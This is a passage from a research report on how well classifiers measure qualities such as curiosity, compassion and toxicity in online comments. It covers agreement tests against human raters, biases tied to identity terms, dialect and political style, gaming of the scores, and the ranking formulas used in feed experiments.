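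The researchers then measured how far each rater's vote was from the average of the other four. If the five votes on a post are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, each rater who said 1 is 0.25 away from the others' average, and the one who said 0 is a full point away, so the average error is 0.4. Over all the posts, a single rater's average error was 0.61. The model was closer to the group than a single rater was for 10 of the 12 values:

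| Value | Model's average error | Single rater's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and physiological needs | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| National security | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Self-respect | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Care, compassion, empathy | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge, informativeness | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Transcendence needs (helping others fulfil themselves) | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Knowledgeable people | 0.47 | 0.66 |
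| Invoking emotions in others | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Spam, reposts, bots | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Restraint (strict social norms that curb desires) | 0.75 | 0.63 |

This comparison supports the classifier better than its accuracy alone, but the two columns aren't exactly comparable. The researchers compared the model with a rounded average of five votes, and each rater with an unrounded average of four. The effect is probably small, because rounding helps the model when it predicts the nearest whole number and hurts it when it doesn't. A model can also get a low error on a three-point scale by giving cautious answers. It would be useful to compare the model with a program that answers 1 for every post, since that program's error could never exceed 1.

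How the researchers chose the posts matters more. Compassion and many other values are rare on X, so the researchers used the model's own answers to balance the sample and include likely examples. They also used a language model to remove posts that an outsider would struggle to understand, which makes the test easier than scoring a real feed.

Balancing the sample this way inflates recall. For compassion, the published precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.81 fit a sample in which the model flagged 17 posts, all correctly, and missed 4 compassionate posts among the 14 it did not flag. If the model flagged 100 of 1,000 posts from a real feed, all correctly, and missed compassion in the other 900 at the same rate, it would overlook about 257 compassionate posts, and its recall would be 28%. Fourteen posts are far too few to estimate that rate well, but the example shows why a recall of 0.81 on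 a balanced sample does not tell us what share of the compassionate posts in a feed the extension would find.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested the whole system by giving three larger language models pairs of feeds, one in its original order and one re-ranked by a person's chosen values. The models picked out the re-ranked feed 71.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than human judges would have given, because one of the three was GPT-4o, which may interpret a value much as the smaller model from the same family does.

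### The alternative annotator test

Comparing average errors doesn't show whether the model's lead over a single rater is more than luck. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 labelled items, although harder tasks may need more.

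The test leaves out one rater at a time. Suppose A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 comments as curious or not. The researchers set A aside and check, comment by comment, whether A or the model agrees better with B and C. If B and C disagree with each other, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the result is a tie. Say there are 65 ties, the model does better on 20 comments, and A does better on 15. The model is then at least as good as A on 85% of the comments, and A is at least as good as the model on 80%. The model beats A if

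ρ<sub>model</sub> > ρ<sub>A</sub> − ε

by a statistically significant margin. Here ρ<sub>model</sub> is 0.85, ρ<sub>A</sub> is 0.80, and ε is an allowance for the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 if the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts. Without the allowance, a lead of 20 comments to 15 could easily be chance. With an allowance of 0.1, the result is significant (p is about 0.006), because the model only has to show that it isn't much worse than A.

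The researchers repeat this for B and C, correct for having run several tests, and accept the model if it beats at least half of the raters. To compare models, they average ρ<sub>model</sub> over the raters. They call this average the average advantage probability, and it is the chance that the model's answer is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen rater.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Raw accuracy can be misleading. When sorting pairs of words into 16 kinds of relationship, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because pairs of crowd workers agreed just 33% of the time. When choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed against expert raters.

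In the dataset closest to conversational quality, experts judged chatbot replies to queer teenagers on ten aspects of emotional support. Every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four other aspects, which Calderon and colleagues note often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. Models therefore need to be tested separately for each attribute.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible model, by this standard, always predicts the majority answer. A model therefore does better on the test by ignoring what a minority of raters see, which suits a developer who wants one score per comment but not anyone who thinks the minority's reading matters.

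### A version for crowd labels

Much of the data behind comment classifiers comes from crowds in which each person labels a few comments and the dataset may not record who labelled what. Omar and colleagues therefore designed a version that doesn't use raters' identities. A computer draws a random sample of the comments, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a second copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both. It does this 300 times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples,

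α<sub>mixed</sub> + 0.1 × (1 − α<sub>human</sub>) > α<sub>human</sub>

The second term allows the model to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. Jigsaw's trained raters had an alpha of 0.44 on compassion. At that level, the mixed panel's alpha would have to stay above about 0.38.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed (35%) with a standard prompt and 95 passed (47%) with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model to the panel raised agreement, so the model was arguably a better choice than another person from the same pool.

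Models did not always agree with human raters, even when the raters agreed strongly with one another. In a dataset about loneliness, agreement (alpha) was 0.90 for the human panels and at most 0.61 when a model replaced one of the raters. In a dataset about persuasion, it fell from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. With the standard prompt, no model passed the test on either dataset or on a hate speech dataset.

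One objection is that a test based on agreement could approve a model that is less accurate than the people it replaces. The researchers could check this on one of the datasets, a set of small photographs with known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human rater, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The same check isn't possible for compassion in comments, because there are no known correct answers.

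Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. Alpha for Jigsaw's trained raters was well above 0.2 on all six attributes, but for its ordinary crowd labels for curiosity it was just below, at 0.193. None of the 20 datasets covers curiosity, compassion or constructiveness, so the 47% figure is only a rough guide to how current models would do on them.

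### Tests on new kinds of text

People often apply classifiers to text unlike the text their developers tested them on. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human labels of civility and concluded that such toxicity models are inadequate for measuring incivility in American news. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later test on tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of political incivility was at most 0.33 at every cut-off the researchers used.

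Both tests changed the setting and the construct being measured. Politicians and news presenters can express contempt in formal language, which a score for comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion may miss. The failures show only that researchers couldn't assume Perspective would work for this task, not that it did badly at the one its developers set.

Prompted language models avoid part of this problem because researchers can specify the definition to use. In *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2025) tested three OpenAI models on 560 YouTube and Twitter comments that object to something another person posted. Trained crowd raters had labelled the comments for seven ways of objecting, including attacking the person, attacking what the person wrote, and telling the person to leave.

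The most striking failure was on attacks on the content of a post, a category on which the raters agreed well (alpha 0.76). GPT-4, given the definition and asked for a yes or no, had an F1 of 0.279. Its precision of 0.172 and recall of 0.736 imply that it applied the label to roughly 370 of the 560 comments, while the raters applied it to 87. It often confused attacks on the content with attacks on the person. It also interpreted "Let's go Brandon", a coded insult to Joe Biden, as encouragement for somebody called Brandon.

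Three of the four prompts limited the models' scores by asking for only one label per comment. The raters had given 647 labels to the 560 comments, so even a perfect model would have missed at least 87 of them. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and a newer one would probably recognise the insult. But Omar and colleagues found whole tasks on which none of the 2026 models they tested could replace a person, so a researcher can't assume that a recent model will be good enough.

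### What researchers did with Perspective's scores

Perspective received more outside scrutiny than any other comment classifier, but many researchers used it for purposes its tests didn't support. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues collected, 18 were critiques of the service. In another 83, researchers tested it against other classifiers. In the remaining 140, they used its scores, in 50 to study online discussion, in 29 to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and in 61 to judge what language models wrote.

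Hartmann and colleagues found that some authors claimed more than the tool could support. Some used the toxicity score to measure toxicity. Others used a related score, such as the one for attacks on identity, as a stand-in for hate speech, and usually admitted that the two differ. In the worst cases, authors used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of AI systems and never mentioned the mismatch.

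Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting researchers select an older version, and announced changes only in a group that it said couldn't cover every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring texts from earlier studies. In RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of opening phrases used to test whether language models produce toxic text, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of models in HELM, a widely used benchmark for language models. A researcher who compared a new model's score with one published a year earlier could have mistaken a change in Perspective for a difference between the models.

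The third problem is circularity. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers and less toxic language models, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. If Perspective gives a sarcastic insult a low toxicity score, a classifier trained on its scores learns to do the same, and the test counts the shared mistake as correct. A classifier that scored the insult correctly would do worse on the test. The same thing can happen with a positive attribute such as curiosity if a developer uses one language model to label comments, trains a smaller model on those labels, and tests it against more labels from the first model.

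Hartmann and colleagues are critics of Perspective, which is unusually well documented, and they concede that its closed competitors may be no better. Most of the evidence concerns toxicity, so it doesn't show how well Perspective's bridging attributes worked. To limit the damage from the shutdown, the researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can compare new classifiers with these fixed scores, which still contain Perspective's mistakes.

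### Why agreement with labels is not yet validity

All the tests above treat human labels, or scores derived from them, as the right answer, so a classifier can pass them and still measure the wrong quality. Hartmann and colleagues argue that good test results do not show that Perspective's labelling scheme captures toxicity, whichever quality the test labels record. If the labels record a different quality, such as offensive language, good results show only how closely Perspective's scores track that quality. If the labels record toxicity, they usually come from the same scheme as Perspective's own training data, so good results show only that the model has learned the scheme.

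The scheme didn't match Jigsaw's published definition, which requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, raters could apply the label for either reason alone. "Rubbish, the bridge opened in 1974" is rude, but few people would leave a discussion over it. A rater following the scheme could call it toxic, and a classifier that agreed would be marked correct despite departing from the definition.

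Researchers don't need labels to test the claim that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues call the claim contested, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger than others. These findings don't refute the claim, because the target of an insult may leave while onlookers stay to read the argument, and total time on the site could still rise. But the findings suggest that the effect depends on the reader, whereas Perspective gives each comment a single score.

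Evidence that a score measures a positive attribute would also have to come from outside the labels. If a curiosity score measures curiosity, it should rise when researchers ask people to write with real interest in the other person's view, and the questions in high-scoring comments should get more answers than rhetorical questions do. The score should also provide information that a count of question marks does not.

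The receptiveness algorithm of Yeomans and colleagues comes closer to this standard than most, because the researchers compared its scores with how opponents and partners responded as well as with raters' judgements. Agreement among raters is not enough on its own. Bao and colleagues' raters mostly agreed with each other about Reddit comments, but their predictions were little better than chance.

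## What the scores respond to besides the intended quality

Psychologists check a new questionnaire for convergent and discriminant validity, and both checks suit a score for comments. A measure has convergent validity if it rises and falls with other measures of the same quality. For example, a compassion score should be higher for comments that their recipients find comforting. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't vary with things unrelated to the quality. For example, a question about a new mosque and an equally curious question about a new car park should get about the same curiosity score.

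A classifier can be accurate and still score two groups of comments differently. If people are ruder about abortion than about gardening, comments on abortion should get lower civility scores. A score is contaminated when it changes but readers' judgement of the quality stays the same. Researchers look for contaminants by changing one word in an otherwise identical sentence, or by comparing scores with human ratings of the same text. This report has already mentioned two contaminants. Some models overrate long comments, and raters in the 2020 project tended to call a comment constructive if they agreed with it.

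### Identity terms and topic

Within months of Perspective's launch, users noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless phrases such as "I am a gay black woman". A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that such phrases often appeared in comments that also contained swear words or other offensive language.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how Jigsaw initially missed the bias in its toxicity model. The model had done well on test data, and Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels. Only a second audit showed that most training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Even if every label was correct, this imbalance could still bias the model. Suppose 70 of every 100 training comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, against 10 of every 100 without it. The model reduces its errors by raising the score whenever the word appears. Test comments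 from the same source have the same imbalance, so raising the score also improves the test result.

Jigsaw altered the model and tested it on sentences of the form "I am..." completed with different identities. Hede and colleagues, who compared Perspective with human ratings of American news in 2021, tested 2,671 words that helped to distinguish three news programmes. They put each word into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered ... to themselves". They judged 65 of the words offensive. Of the rest, 50 raised the toxicity score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or more. These included "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "women", "killed" and "Dick", which in these programmes was always a person's name. Jigsaw's changes had evidently not removed the association with toxicity, even for some identities they were meant to cover.

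Another 325 inoffensive words raised scores by a smaller amount. Common neutral words averaged 0.09 across the five sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and these 325 scored at least two standard deviations higher. They include "Republican", "Democrats", "church", "toddler", "she" and "you". Hede and colleagues suspect that "you" scores higher because online insults often address the reader, and "she" because many of them are about women. An extra 0.02 won't get a comment removed, but it can affect a researcher's average over a whole programme or the order of posts in a feed that sorts by small differences.

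The same thing could happen to a score for a good quality. If most training comments that mention cancer are kind, a compassion model may give a high score to any post that mentions it, including a hospital's notice about parking. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues added comments that mention identities to their dataset as a precaution, but Stray and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for each attribute, which isn't enough to tell whether the precaution worked. Stray's team ran into a related problem in their 2024–25 feed experiment, where they dropped Perspective's scores for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language because these flagged too many constructive posts.

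### Dialect

Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that toxicity models also respond to the dialect a person writes in. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English, or by self-identified African Americans, as offensive. VentureBeat reported that Sap's team tested Perspective as well as their own models, and that Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with dialect in their samples of tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias in the same direction that year in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

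Unlike the problem with identity terms, this one came from errors in the labels themselves. When Sap and colleagues told raters the likely dialect of a tweet, the raters became significantly less likely to call it offensive. They had presumably been mistaking ordinary expressions for rude ones. A held-out test can't reveal this error, because its labels contain the same misreadings.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two studies that complicate the question of who makes the mistake, one designed to include a wide range of raters and the other a wide range of posts. In the study of many posts, conservative raters and those with more traditional values rated posts in African American English as more offensive. In the study of many raters, none of these links was significant, and white and Black raters did not differ significantly either. Hiring Black raters may not be enough to solve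 the problem, but a result found in only one of two studies is weak evidence for a hiring policy.

Jigsaw's best-known remedy was a large public dataset, released in 2019, with labels for toxicity and for the identity groups that comments mention. The identity labels help with comments about gay people, for example, but do little for writers whose grammar the raters misread.

The evidence on scores for good qualities is recent and indirect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked general language models to score tweets from 1 to 5 for positive and negative traits. For positive traits, tweets in African American English received low scores (1 or 2) more often than tweets in Standard American English in 83.3% of the comparisons, and tweets in Standard American English received high scores (4 or 5) more often in 91.7%. The pattern was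 reversed for negative traits. The bias grew when a model compared two tweets side by side, so a site that ranks comments by asking a model which of two is better could make it worse.

Nobody seems to have published a dialect test of scores for curiosity, compassion or constructiveness. There is reason to expect a problem, because several older models of constructiveness reward connectives such as "therefore" and other marks of formal prose, and Jigsaw's seven surveyed raters all had university degrees and lived in one metropolitan area. In an inexpensive test, people who speak both dialects could write the same comment in each, and researchers could compare the scores. Readers fluent in both would need to confirm that the two versions are equally kind or equally well argued.

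### Political lean

The best evidence on political lean concerns incivility and comes from the same news study. Hede and colleagues used 51 transcripts from February 2019, 17 each from *Hannity* on Fox, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and *PBS NewsHour*. One rater marked the notably uncivil turns (a turn is one person's uninterrupted speech). Pairs of other raters then scored 219 passages of about 200 words on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The pairs agreed well, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.86.

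| Programme | Uncivil turns per episode, by a human rater | Toxic turns per episode, by Perspective | Incivility of passages, human raters (1–10) | Toxicity of passages, Perspective (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox) | 4.53 | 6.18 | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC) | 1.24 | 0.29 | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 0.29 | 1.41 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People rated PBS clearly more civil than MSNBC, but Perspective rated MSNBC more civil. Perspective overrated incivility on PBS, which reported on killings and sexual abuse and whose guests sometimes used strong words. For example, a teacher at a school that had suffered a shooting called the idea of arming teachers the "stupidest" she had heard. Perspective also missed contempt on MSNBC that was expressed as mockery. In one passage, the host congratulates the president on inventing Fourth of July fireworks and predicts that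 he will soon claim to have invented baseball and rap music. Raters gave the passage 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.10.

The commentators on Fox used name-calling, which Perspective is good at detecting. If writers on one side of politics favour insults and writers on the other favour irony, ranking posts by a score that detects only insults will demote the first group's posts more often, even when readers find both equally hostile. Three programmes can't establish that the two sides differ in this way. *Hannity* and *Maddow* each reflect one host's style, the raters were all undergraduates at one university, and 81 of the 105 passages chosen for their incivility came from Fox.

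Scores for good qualities need the same comparison, but apparently nobody has published one. A researcher could collect equally well-argued comments for and against, say, stricter gun laws, have liberals and conservatives judge them, and check whether the reasoning and respect scores are higher for one side. Including both groups would be essential because none of the raters Jigsaw surveyed called themselves moderate or conservative.

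### Missing context

Classifiers miss mockery partly because the words alone are polite. Questions that look sincere cause the same problem. "What did you mean by that?" is a request for clarification after a confusing remark but a challenge after an insult, and a model whose only input is the comment gives it the same curiosity score in both cases.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues showed Jigsaw's raters each comment without the ones before or after it, so the raters had no more information than the model. One of the dataset's examples of curiosity asks whether France is sexist because Marine Le Pen lost an election, or whether she lost because France is sexist. The writer might be puzzled or might be mocking someone else in the thread. Raters also struggled when a new batch of comments contained the jargon of a specialised online community. The researchers recommend giving future raters the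 neighbouring comments and some social background. Jigsaw had already helped researchers in Athens build a toxicity dataset whose raters could see the previous comment.

The effect of giving the model the thread is less clear. Dencker and colleagues cite three earlier studies of replies to hate in which adding the preceding text improved classification, but adding the parent post made little difference to their own models.

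If seeing the rest of the thread adds little to a classifier's accuracy, one reason may be that most replies make their purpose plain on their own. Another may be that these models, which are small by current standards, can't make much use of a conversation. Average scores also make the problem hard to see. If the thread reverses the meaning of 4 comments in 100, a model that ignores it can still be right about 96 of them, and one that uses it perfectly can gain only 4 points. Yet those 4 would include sarcastic thank-yous and loaded questions, which a ranking by respect or curiosity should be least likely to promote.

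One of the five ranking methods in Stray and colleagues' feed experiment had a way to avoid the difficulty. It used GPT-4o to check whether a general American audience could understand a post on its own, and it did not insert posts from X or Facebook that failed this check or seemed sarcastic. On Reddit it excluded satire, since readers often need to know the community to get the joke. This suited a method that picked posts from a large stock, but a method that re-ranks an existing feed still has to rank the sarcastic and satirical posts in it.

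In the same experiment, a post's score could depend on words its writer didn't write. When a post had a photo or video, the researchers added its alternative text, the description that platforms supply for blind users, to the text the classifiers scored. On Facebook, an AI system had often written that description, so two people who posted the same caption could get different scores because software described their pictures differently.

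### Language and culture

Cultural differences could distort a score if people in different countries mean different things by "constructive". Psychologists have suggested that people in individualist societies such as the United States prefer logical argument, which means taking a clear position and supporting it, while people in collectivist societies such as India prefer dialectical argument, which means weighing opposing views and looking for a middle way.

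Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, tested whether a comment's style affects how constructive it seems. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write comments in two styles for Reddit threads about homophobia and Islamophobia, and crowd workers confirmed which style each comment followed. Then 99 people, about half from each of two countries, saw pairs of comments that took the same side in different styles and chose the more constructive one in each pair. GPT-4 did the same task.

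Americans chose the dialectical comment in 73% of pairs and Indians in 65%, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The gap between people and GPT-4 was larger, with people overall choosing the dialectical comment in 68% of pairs and GPT-4 in 84%. People most often mentioned solutions (23% of the reasons they gave for their choices) and logic and facts (21%). GPT-4 most often mentioned balance between viewpoints (25%) and politeness (24%), each of which made up 18% of people's reasons.

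A prompted classifier with this habit would score even-handed comments too high and firm, well-supported ones too low, relative to what readers want. But the sample was small, the participants all worked in English for an online research site, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The finding that Indians and Americans largely agree may not extend to Indians who comment in Hindi or Tamil. Still, the finding suggests checking a model against ordinary readers in each country before assuming that cultural differences are the main risk.

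Comparisons between languages can mislead when the samples were collected differently. Dencker and colleagues' raters found constructive elements in 20.7% of the English replies and 13.5% of the Danish ones. Part of the English set came from a collection that other researchers had built around prosocial responses to hate, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Danes are less constructive.

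### Overlap between attributes

Discriminant validity also requires the attributes to be distinct from one another. If two scores always rise and fall together, they probably measure the same thing. When Stray and colleagues prepared Perspective's scores for their experiment, they dropped severe toxicity because it was nearly identical to toxicity. They also averaged the scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation into one because the three were so strongly correlated.

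The developers removed the nuance score because it mostly picked up comment length, which they blame on poor training data. Its AUC on the test comments was 0.88, slightly better than the 0.87 for reasoning and for curiosity, both of which they kept, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. Length could also account for part of the overlap between the nuance and reasoning scores in the study by Kyrychenko and colleagues, who merged the two.

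When scores overlap, a ranking formula that counts each one separately can count the same quality more than once. In the version of the experiment that also pushed down harmful posts, the six positive attributes each had a weight of 1/6. Fearmongering and stereotyping each had a weight of −1/6, while scapegoating, outrage and alienation were merged and shared a weight of −1/6. If the total negative weight had been split equally among all five, the last three would have had a combined weight of −3/10, nearly twice as much, for what may be a single quality.

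The formula still treated toxicity, insult, identity attack and threat as four attributes, each weighted −1/8, although an ordinary insult fits the definitions of both toxicity and insult. Suppose a post contains a sincere question and one insult, and scores 0.9 for curiosity, toxicity and insult and 0 for everything else. The question adds 0.15 to its ranking score and the insult subtracts about 0.23, so the total is negative. If the insult counted only once, it would subtract about 0.11 and the total would be positive.

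It is unclear how many separate qualities the set measures. Constructiveness and toxicity were uncorrelated in the 2020 project, which is good evidence for at least two, roughly the substance of a comment and its hostility. The definitions of affinity, compassion and respect all describe some form of goodwill towards another person, so their scores may well be correlated.

Correlated scores can have different causes, however. People who look for scapegoats are usually angry, so the qualities may occur together in real comments. Raters may fail to separate them, particularly when one person judges six attributes in a minute or two. Or the model may rely on the same surface cue for both. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing how strongly two attributes correlate in the human labels and in the scores. If the correlation is much stronger in the scores, the model is failing to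 separate qualities that people can distinguish. If independent raters, each judging only one attribute, still produce the same correlation, the qualities probably occur together.

### Gaming

Anything that raises a score without improving the comment gives writers a way to cheat. For example, someone who knows the attributes could rewrite "The council should keep the library open" as "Thanks for raising this. I may be wrong, but as a parent I've seen how much the library matters. What does everyone else think?" The new version adds signs of respect, a personal story and a question, but no further reason to keep the library open. A language model can write it instantly and invent the child. Such a story may fool human readers too, since Kubin and colleagues found that people seldom doubt an opponent's account of a personal experience.

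In the second half of their study, Shahid and colleagues showed how easily rewriting a comment changes the measurable signs of constructiveness. They recruited another 103 people to comment on the same kinds of threads. Half wrote alone. The others wrote a draft and then asked GPT-4 to revise it, choosing from requests such as using logic and facts or a polite tone. These participants could accept, edit or reject the revision.

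Among the 87 comments that used GPT-4's suggestions, the average length rose from 49 words to 73, and a politeness measure rose from 9.86 to 12.44. Perspective's toxicity score fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Earlier researchers used connectives and reasoning verbs to detect constructive comments, and the rewrites contained more of both than their extra length would explain. The meaning stayed fairly close to the draft, with an average similarity of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is identical.

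One reported improvement looks like a mistake. The researchers say that readability rose from 5.85 to 14.79, but they used the SMOG index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher score means harder text. Some participants seem to have noticed, since they complained of essay-like prose and "HR-sounding language".

Other people nevertheless judged comments written with GPT-4's help more constructive than unassisted ones in 64% of pairs, and preferred comments written entirely by GPT-4 to those written by people in 74%. Human raters would therefore have labelled the rewritten comments constructive, so checking a classifier against their labels would not expose the rewriting as gaming.

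Many participants said GPT-4's rewrite expressed their point better than they had, and a clearer comment helps readers. In 12 cases, though, GPT-4 changed the opinion. An Indian participant who wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage got back a comment in favour of it. Another had called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 replaced with "deep-seated religious commitment". Ranking comments by score would presumably reward both edits, even though each misrepresents what the person thinks.

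These participants were trying to be constructive, as the researchers had asked. A stricter test of gaming would keep the argument the same, add only thanks, hedges, questions or an invented story, and measure how much each addition changes the score and whether readers find the comment more useful. Stray and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because their browser extension changed what participants saw and gave the people writing the posts no reason to write differently. They expect that a platform that adopted such a ranking for everyone would encourage more constructive posts from journalists, politicians and other prominent accounts. Those accounts also have the most to gain from learning which phrases raise the score.

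## How scores reorder feeds, and what field experiments found

A site that scores posts on one attribute can put the highest score first, but if it scores several, it must decide how much each one counts. Böwing and Gildersleve compared ways of ranking the comments at Der Standard and found that the choice of rule can dramatically change the vocabulary, tone and readability of the top comments. Ranking by a predictive model made these differences larger, but other elements of the ranking rule often mattered more than the model.

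### From scores to an order

Stray and colleagues published the rules behind their Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested five new ways of ordering feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Two used Perspective's scores. Participants installed a browser extension that ran when they opened one of the sites. It took the first batch of posts the platform had chosen for them (50 on Reddit and X, 10 and then 35 more on Facebook) and sent the text to the researchers' server. The server scored and sorted the batch and returned it within half a second. Ads and posts without text stayed where they were.

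The ranker called Uprank Bridging sorted posts by the average of six positive attributes. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used a fuller rule:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Bridging is the same average of six. Persuasion covers manipulative or hostile rhetoric. It is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a merged score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Toxicity is the average of four older Perspective scores. Multiplied out, the two rules give these weights:

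| Attributes | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect, curiosity | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| Fearmongering, stereotyping | not used | −1/6 each |
| Scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation | not used | −1/18 each |
| Toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat | not used | −1/8 each |

The positive weights in the last column add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so a post's score can range from −1 to 1.

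Suppose two posts discuss rent control. Post A tells the moving story of a neighbour's eviction and then blames landlords as a class. It averages 0.60 for bridging, 0.50 for persuasion and 0.30 for toxicity. Post B asks what happened to rents in a city that tried rent control, and averages 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. Uprank Bridging puts A first, because 0.60 is more than 0.35. The full rule puts B first:

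A: 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20

B: 0.35 − 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.275

The reversal depends on the size of the penalty, since A would still come first with any penalty below about 0.38. Stray and colleagues don't explain why they use one half.

Averaging also favours posts that score modestly on every attribute over posts that score highly on only one. A post that asks one excellent question might score 0.9 for curiosity and 0 for the other five positive attributes, for a bridging average of 0.15. A post that scores 0.3 on all six would rank above it, though readers might not find that post especially curious, kind or well reasoned. Ranking by the highest of the six scores would reward a single strength, but one classifier's mistake could then put a post at the top of the feed.

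Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If the reasoning scores in a batch run from 0 to 0.8 and the compassion scores from 0 to 0.2, reasoning will mostly decide the order. Putting the scores on a common scale first would prevent this, but the published rule doesn't include that step.

The platform's own algorithm still picks the 50 posts in the batch, based on predicted engagement. The reordering within the batch depends only on the text, so a post by the participant's sister gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. On average, posts moved by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

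### An early test on news comments

Before Jigsaw's scores reached live feeds, Saltz and colleagues at Jigsaw tested single attributes on mock comment sections. They used real comments on two New York Times articles: a guide to the 100 best restaurants in New York (556 comments) and an opinion piece about partisan politics (1,317). For each article they made four lists of ten comments. One kept the newspaper's order, and the other three held the comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories, respectively.

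The researchers randomly assigned 460 American news readers to one of the four kinds of list. Each person scrolled through the dining comments and then the politics comments on a mock phone screen, thinking aloud for a minute or two, and rated each section afterwards. This table gives the differences from the newspaper's order for the politics article. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

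| Rating of the politics comments | Curiosity | Constructiveness | Personal stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1–5) | −0.37* | −0.40* | −0.17 |
| Others would treat me with respect (1–4) | +0.31* | +0.28 | +0.15 |
| Informative (1–4) | +0.51* | +0.56* | −0.01 |
| Trustworthy (1–4) | +0.44* | +0.47* | +0.23 |
| Interesting (1–4) | +0.38* | +0.42* | +0.09 |
| I would read such comments again (1–5) | +0.37 | +0.34 | −0.23 |
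| Commenters are favourable to Democrats (1–5) | +0.33 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| Commenters are favourable to Republicans (1–5) | +0.26 | +0.38* | +0.12 |

On the dining article, almost nothing changed, though readers found the constructive comments and the personal stories more informative than the newspaper's order (by 0.36 and 0.31). They rated the curious comments less informative than either, apparently because they wanted recommendations and the curious comments asked questions. Personal stories told dining readers what a restaurant was like, but some politics readers found them emotional or biased. This seems at odds with Kubin and colleagues' finding that people have more respect for opponents who share personal experiences, though Kubin's participants judged one person and Saltz's judged a whole comment section.

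The gains in informativeness and trustworthiness have the strongest statistical support, with p-values of 0.001 or less. Saltz and colleagues put respect in the title of their paper, but only the curiosity list raised it significantly, and the effect of ranking on respect across both articles fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). The study made 42 comparisons with the newspaper's order, so one or two of the narrower results could be due to chance.

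Each ranking also produced only one list per article, so readers may have liked those ten comments for reasons that wouldn't apply to another ten constructive comments. Length is one possible reason, because the constructiveness list had the longest comments. Some readers admired them as carefully thought out, but many objected, and one found it "a little exhausting to read it all". The study didn't include a list of the ten longest comments, which would have shown whether the classifier added anything to a word count.

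### Moving hostile posts on X

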